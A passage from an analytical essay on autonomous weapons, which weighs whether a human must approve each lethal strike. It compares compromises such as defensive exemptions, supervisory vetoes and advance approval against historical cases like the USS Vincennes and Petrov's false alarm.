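4. An army that waits will therefore tend to lose to them, and defeat would be worse than the extra mistakes.

How much human approval slows an army down depends on the attack. Omand's example is a warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. That leaves too little time to react, but an exemption for missile defence would cover it. For an attack on a building, the army can use software to find and study the target and still take an hour to decide. The war in Ukraine has not yet shown that armies must give up human approval to fight effectively. Ukrainian officials credited drones with more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed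 by the end of 2025, and few of those drones were fully autonomous. This could change if armies acquire many more drones than they have people to fly them.

Speed also multiplies errors. The comparison with stock trading is awkward for Dear because automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* cites that crash as evidence that machines can go wrong more dramatically and less predictably than people. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades afterwards, but an army can't cancel a strike. Suppose that new software confuses pipe trucks with launchers and the army needs an hour to notice. A force that attacks five vehicles an hour can destroy at most five trucks, while one that attacks 200 an hour might destroy dozens.

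If both sides use fast systems, an error could also start or widen a war. One country's air defences might fire at a false track, as Hawley says a Patriot did, and hit a neighbour's aircraft. If the neighbour's weapons respond within seconds, the two sides may be exchanging missiles before either government learns that radar interference caused the first shot. Waiting for human approval would give the governments a chance to find out first.

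The third step is partly self-fulfilling, since each side's expectation that the other will drop the requirement leads it to do the same. An essay in E-International Relations (2021) calls this a security dilemma and predicts that attempts at a ban will fail. It also notes that states have banned chemical weapons, and that they banned blinding lasers before anyone used them. Autonomy is harder to control because much of the technology is civilian. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for approval.

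Even if all four steps are right, they show only that obeying the requirement could prevent an army from winning, which does not refute the argument from accountability. Other rules of war can have the same effect. For example, an army may not kill its prisoners merely because the enemy does so and guarding them ties up troops. But the size of the disadvantage matters, because a rule that regularly let aggressors win would not protect many civilians. Supporters of the competitive argument therefore need evidence that requiring approval makes that much difference, and so far they have offered mainly predictions.

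### Exempting defence against objects

One compromise lets weapons fire without approval at missiles, shells and uncrewed drones, but not at people. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon's directive permits supervised autonomous weapons for urgent defence, especially of bases and vehicles under mass attack. The compromise fits the argument from accountability well, because destroying a missile or an uncrewed drone doesn't normally kill anyone, so there is no death to answer for, while waiting for approval could be fatal.

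But the Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so an exemption based on a weapon's intended target would cover every mistake of this kind. It would be safer to base the exemption on what else the weapon could hit. Very little except a missile flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second, whereas Patriot could reach far into airspace full of friendly aircraft. Armies could restrict the automatic mode to airspace closed to crewed aircraft and require approval everywhere else. Friendly aircraft were still being misidentified in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025).

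If a weapon used in this way kills someone, the person who switched on the automatic mode can explain that decision, and whoever declared the airspace clear can explain theirs. The British inquiry into the Tornado obtained a detailed explanation of this sort, although nobody was punished.

### A veto in place of approval

Another compromise puts the human on the loop, with the power to stop an attack. Miller (2025) argues that human-on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under restrictive conditions, but that states should prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop.

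The main weakness of a veto is that a distracted or unsure operator lets the attack go ahead, whereas a requirement for approval would prevent it. Staying alert is also hard when nothing happens for hours. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon at all. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems and reached a similar view, finding that automation had left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role.

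The number of targets matters too. Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, can deal with more than 100 at once. A supervisor with one minute to review 100 targets would have 0.6 seconds for each, barely longer than it takes to press a button.

After a wrongful death, investigators can ask the supervisor why the attack went ahead, and blame one who ignored a clear warning. But a supervisor who had no real chance to notice the mistake may become a moral crumple zone. This nearly happened to the officer whom the Army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18. A veto is more useful for stopping a series of errors, because a supervisor who watches the drone destroy one pipe truck can switch it off before it finds another.

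### Approval in advance

A commander can also approve attacks beforehand, within limits of place, time and type of target. The commander of a ship with Aegis already does this by choosing among sets of rules, called doctrines, for the threats the ship may face, as War on the Rocks explains. Omand would go further by having commanders tell the software how much weight to give to military gain and to civilian harm. The software would log its calculations, and the commander who set the weights would answer for any mistake. He thinks this would make responsibility easier to trace than it is when a soldier decides in three seconds under fire.

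Such a log would show if a commander had given civilian lives too little weight. It would be less useful in the truck case, because the software misidentified the truck as a launcher. That error could have occurred even with humane weights, and changing the weights would not have corrected it.

Limits on where and when a weapon operates do more to prevent this sort of mistake. Miller's examples of favourable conditions include a short range, a small warhead, software that can't change itself during the mission, and an area that civilians left long ago. A commander who accepts such limits has a better idea of what the weapon will hit.

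Approving a class of targets may still not amount to approving a particular killing. The commander on the desert road approved attacks on rocket launchers, but the drone attacked whatever its software labelled a rocket launcher, and that class included a truck carrying pipes. The commander therefore approved the killing of launcher crews and accepted some risk to other people, but did not approve the killing of these three. Others can hold the commander to account for that risk, including the choice of road and the hours of operation, but not for the choice of this truck.

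When the limits are tighter, a commander who approves an attack in advance knows more about what the drone will hit. If scouts have just checked the road and the drone flies for only five minutes, the commander may know as much as an operator looking at a screen. If it flies all day, the commander knows much less. Advance approval is authorisation in the strict sense only if the limits leave one possible target. But a commander who knows the road as well as the operator can explain an attack about as fully, and accountability then gives little reason to insist that a human approve each strike.

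## If the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do

Suppose that a drone kills fewer civilians when it fires by itself than when it waits for an operator. A rule requiring the operator's approval would then lead to more civilian deaths, though someone would be answerable for them. This problem would arise even if approval worked as intended, so careful reviewers and fast data links might not remove it. Turing's plea for fair play for machines would also count against the rule.

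### The case against the human soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It can carry sensors that people lack, and combine information from many sources faster than they can. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Finally, robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, which might deter some of them.

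Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and the rate was nearly twice as high among those who were very angry. About 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Arkin did not expect robots to be perfect. He wrote that software still had to get much better at telling civilians from combatants, and that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed.

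Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier, who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls anger. Heller, a law professor who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, cites decades of psychology to show that no such soldier exists. He includes fatigue, which is not among Arkin's six reasons. In one study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, Patriot operators made more mistakes when misleading information about an aircraft came early, because they gave too little weight to the correct information that followed.

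Heller thinks operators who supervise weapons have many of the same weaknesses, as well as automation bias and its opposite, undue distrust of the machine. He would have people make their decisions before the fighting starts, choosing lawful targets and establishing that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls this "meaningful human certification". The people who do it have time to think and are not under fire.

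Much of this evidence concerns frightened, exhausted soldiers on the ground. A drone operator is in less danger and can go home to sleep. Arkin's point about self-preservation is therefore a reason to send a robot instead of a soldier, but not a reason to remove the robot's operator. Better sensors and faster processing can help an operator too. The evidence about biased thinking and overload is more relevant, because these problems also affect people at screens.

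### Ideal machines and mixed errors

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that Heller makes the reverse mistake by comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. They traced two of his accuracy figures to companies selling the technology. One firm claimed 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. The other figure, nearly 95 per cent, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Recognition software has improved since then, but a high score on a company's own test still does not show how often the software would make mistakes in war, where the enemy may disguise a launcher as a pipe truck.

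In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz also doubt that removing emotion makes killing more humane, pointing out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars and genocides. A robot that feels no anger may commit fewer crimes of revenge, but it also feels no horror that could make it refuse an order to massacre civilians. Arkin's robots would need software that refuses such orders, and whoever gives the orders may also control the software.

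Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison between humans and machines. Armies mostly combine the two, and errors arise from the combination. People choose and label the training data and decide which behaviour counts as suspicious, and the software's output then influences what other people believe. In the truck example, engineers left drilling equipment out of the training pictures, the software produced the wrong label, and the operator accepted it and approved the strike. Calling the strike a human error or a machine error would be arbitrary.

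Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, gives a similar account of intelligence work. She told Keating, for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), that there were always bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

Bo's point does not fully answer the objection, because an army could still compare the same drones with and without an approval step and count the civilians killed by mistake in each case. No public field data or tests from 2025 or 2026 appear to make this comparison. Bo notes that statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so there is no benchmark for judging the machine. The records may not allow a later comparison either. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine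 whether AI had played a part in 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians. The experiments on cadets compared people with and without machine advice, not machines with and without human approval. For now, both sides rely on individual cases.

### Attacks that people approved

Arkin and Heller both cite the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew misinterpreted data from their Aegis system and concluded that the airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers judged it a threat and ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed it nine miles from the ship. All 290 people on board died.

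In this case the machine had the right information and the people got it wrong, which is good evidence for Arkin's claim about scenario fulfilment. It does not show that Aegis would have held fire if it had been in control, because recording the right altitude is different from deciding whether to shoot. Nor does it show that people in general were bound to misjudge the aircraft. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* recounts that people aboard another American ship, USS Sides, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

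A person authorised the attack on Iran Air Flight 655, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no one was to face discipline. The Pentagon's leaders said the mistakes did not result from negligence, and a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directs the withdrawal of one administrative censure. But the inquiry did establish what the crew had believed and why. The Pentagon also planned to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically, which supports Bo's view that the crew and their equipment produced the error together.

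In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had flown past to look at the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi ones. Controllers in a radar aircraft, whose job included keeping track of friendly flights, did not correct them. Only one officer faced a court martial, which acquitted him. The Air Power Development Centre's *Shoot Dont Shoot* (2021), an Australian study of decisions about whether to shoot, is dedicated to those killed and to the passengers of Flight 655.

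The shootdown shows that trained people can misidentify a target they are looking directly at, and that adding more people does not guarantee that one will speak up. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better, because electronic checks had also failed to identify the helicopters as friendly, and a weapon that relied on them might have fired too.

Ray Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. As Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People*, the platoon had been fighting in the mountains for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for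 it.

Nobody had to reconstruct who was responsible, which is what defenders of human authorisation want. But his judgement failed even though he had good troops and several sources that agreed. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants people to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, because he thinks machines calculate probabilities but cannot judge what people intend. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His case supports giving commanders better advice, but it does not show that a human would decide better than a machine, because the human in it was wrong.

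### Petrov and the false alarm

The best-known case on the other side is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computers reported the launch of five American missiles. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. He was right, because sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

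Petrov used his knowledge of how wars start, which the computer's calculation did not include. A reviewer who only checked that the alarm met the system's criteria would have passed it on. The case therefore shows that a human check can catch a machine's error, at least when the person has independent reasons for doubt and is free to act on them.

Petrov's case doesn't show how often people act as he did. He is famous because he was right, and someone who dismissed a real attack would have been remembered differently. Three weeks earlier, as Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, and that was also a human decision. Petrov would not have been the person authorising a nuclear strike, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

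In the Iranian school strike, people missed a change that software might have caught. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would have been unlikely to make that error because it could have compared old and new satellite images. That is plausible if the software had used sources beyond the outdated database.

### Twelve deaths or eight

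Suppose an army must choose whether to carry out 1,000 strikes with or without human approval, and the military results would be the same either way. With approval, the strikes wrongfully kill twelve people, and someone can be held accountable for each death. Without approval, they wrongfully kill eight, and nobody can be held accountable for any of the deaths.

The army should first ask where the four extra deaths come from. If a human can only refuse targets that the software proposes, they cannot add a wrong target to the list. So if the proposals stay the same, requiring human approval should lead to no more wrongful attacks than letting the software fire at all of them. Human authorisation could still lead to extra deaths in several ways. Operators might choose targets themselves, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Engineers might let the software propose doubtful targets because they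 expect a human to check them. Or the wait for approval might give civilians time to walk into the area.

The army can deal with the first two by requiring both the software and a human to be confident before anyone fires. On the Vincennes, this rule might have saved the airliner if the software had classified it correctly. But more real targets would escape. Delay is harder to fix, although the operator can check the area again before firing. If none of these remedies works, the army does have to choose between twelve deaths and eight, and the answer depends on why accountability matters.

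If victims have a right to accountability that saving lives cannot override, the army must keep the human approval step. This is close to Sparrow's view that killing people without accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. But nobody knows before the strikes who will die. If the risk is spread evenly, removing the approval step lowers the chance of being wrongfully killed by a third for everyone living near the targets, and many of them would probably choose that. An army that insists on human approval for their sake would be protecting a right they might prefer to give up. However, nobody has asked them, and it would be convenient for an army to assume that the people it endangers have waived their right to an explanation.

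If accountability matters only because it reduces later errors, its value depends on how much it reduces them. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes a year, and inquiries into the deaths cut the human error rate by 10 per cent each year while the machine's stays the same. The yearly toll with human approval falls from 12 to 10.8, then 9.7 and 8.7, and drops below the machine's eight in the fifth year. Because of the extra deaths in the early years, the total with approval stays higher until the tenth. If engineers also cut the machine's errors by 10 per cent a year, the toll with approval always stays higher. Engineers can learn from a drone's records without anyone to blame, so on this view the case for human approval is weak unless it reduces errors faster than engineering alone would.

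Accountability may instead be one good among others, which an army has to weigh against lives. Human approval is then better only if a wrongful death is more than 1.5 times as bad when nobody can answer for it as when somebody can, because only then are the eight unanswered deaths worse than the twelve answered ones.

This assumes that someone can answer for all twelve deaths. If operators approve some of the strikes without enough information or time, no one can answer for the deaths from those strikes either, and the required value rises.

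| Of the twelve deaths with approval, number someone can answer for | Approval is better only if an unanswered death is |
|---|---|
| 12 | more than 1.5 times as bad |
| 8 | more than 2 times as bad |
| 6 | more than 3 times as bad |
| 4 or fewer | (approval is never better) |

Heller's argument about criminal law implies that the first number is low. Soldiers' honest mistakes are not usually war crimes either, so he asks whether machines would cause more unpunishable deaths than soldiers do. The Vincennes and Black Hawk cases suggest that he is right if being answerable means facing punishment. Bo replies that the law should change, because officials too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. The number may be much closer to twelve, as it was for Ramos, if being answerable means having to explain the decision.

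The people who certify the weapon and the commander who activates it can answer for some of the eight deaths the machine causes, so the assumption that nobody can is also too strong. If they can answer for three of the eight, an unanswered death must be more than 1.8 times as bad as an answered one for human approval to be better. Arkin himself lists assigning responsibility clearly among the problems that designers still have to solve.

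The comparison also assumes that the army carries out the same number of strikes either way. If removing the human lets it carry out more than 1,500 strikes, it will wrongfully kill more than twelve people despite the lower error rate.

### One fault in every drone

An average of eight deaths can also include a small chance of a disaster. Suppose the twelve human errors are independent and kill one person each. A campaign of 1,000 strikes would then wrongfully kill fewer than 25 people more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose the drones normally kill four people wrongfully per campaign, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that makes the whole fleet attack the wrong vehicles and kill 400 more. The average is still eight, since 1 per cent of 400 is four, but one campaign in a hundred would wrongfully kill 404 people.

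Such a fault is hard to measure in advance. An army would have a 60 per cent chance of running 50 campaigns without encountering it, and would then record about four deaths per campaign, half the true average. A machine's good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same record from people whose mistakes are independent.

But human errors are not always independent. The Patriot crews had the same poor training, and everyone who reviewed the Iranian school relied on the same database. The biases that Heller describes could also lead many soldiers to make the same mistake. And once engineers find a software fault, they can correct it throughout the fleet faster than an army can retrain its soldiers.

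Human approval can limit the damage from a fleet-wide fault if operators check the pictures themselves, since one of them may notice the pipes and warn the others. It adds little if they all trust the label. An army can also limit the damage without approving each strike, by sending a few drones first and inspecting what they hit before launching the rest. Someone has to decide after that inspection whether to continue, and that person can be held accountable if the drones hit another truck by mistake.
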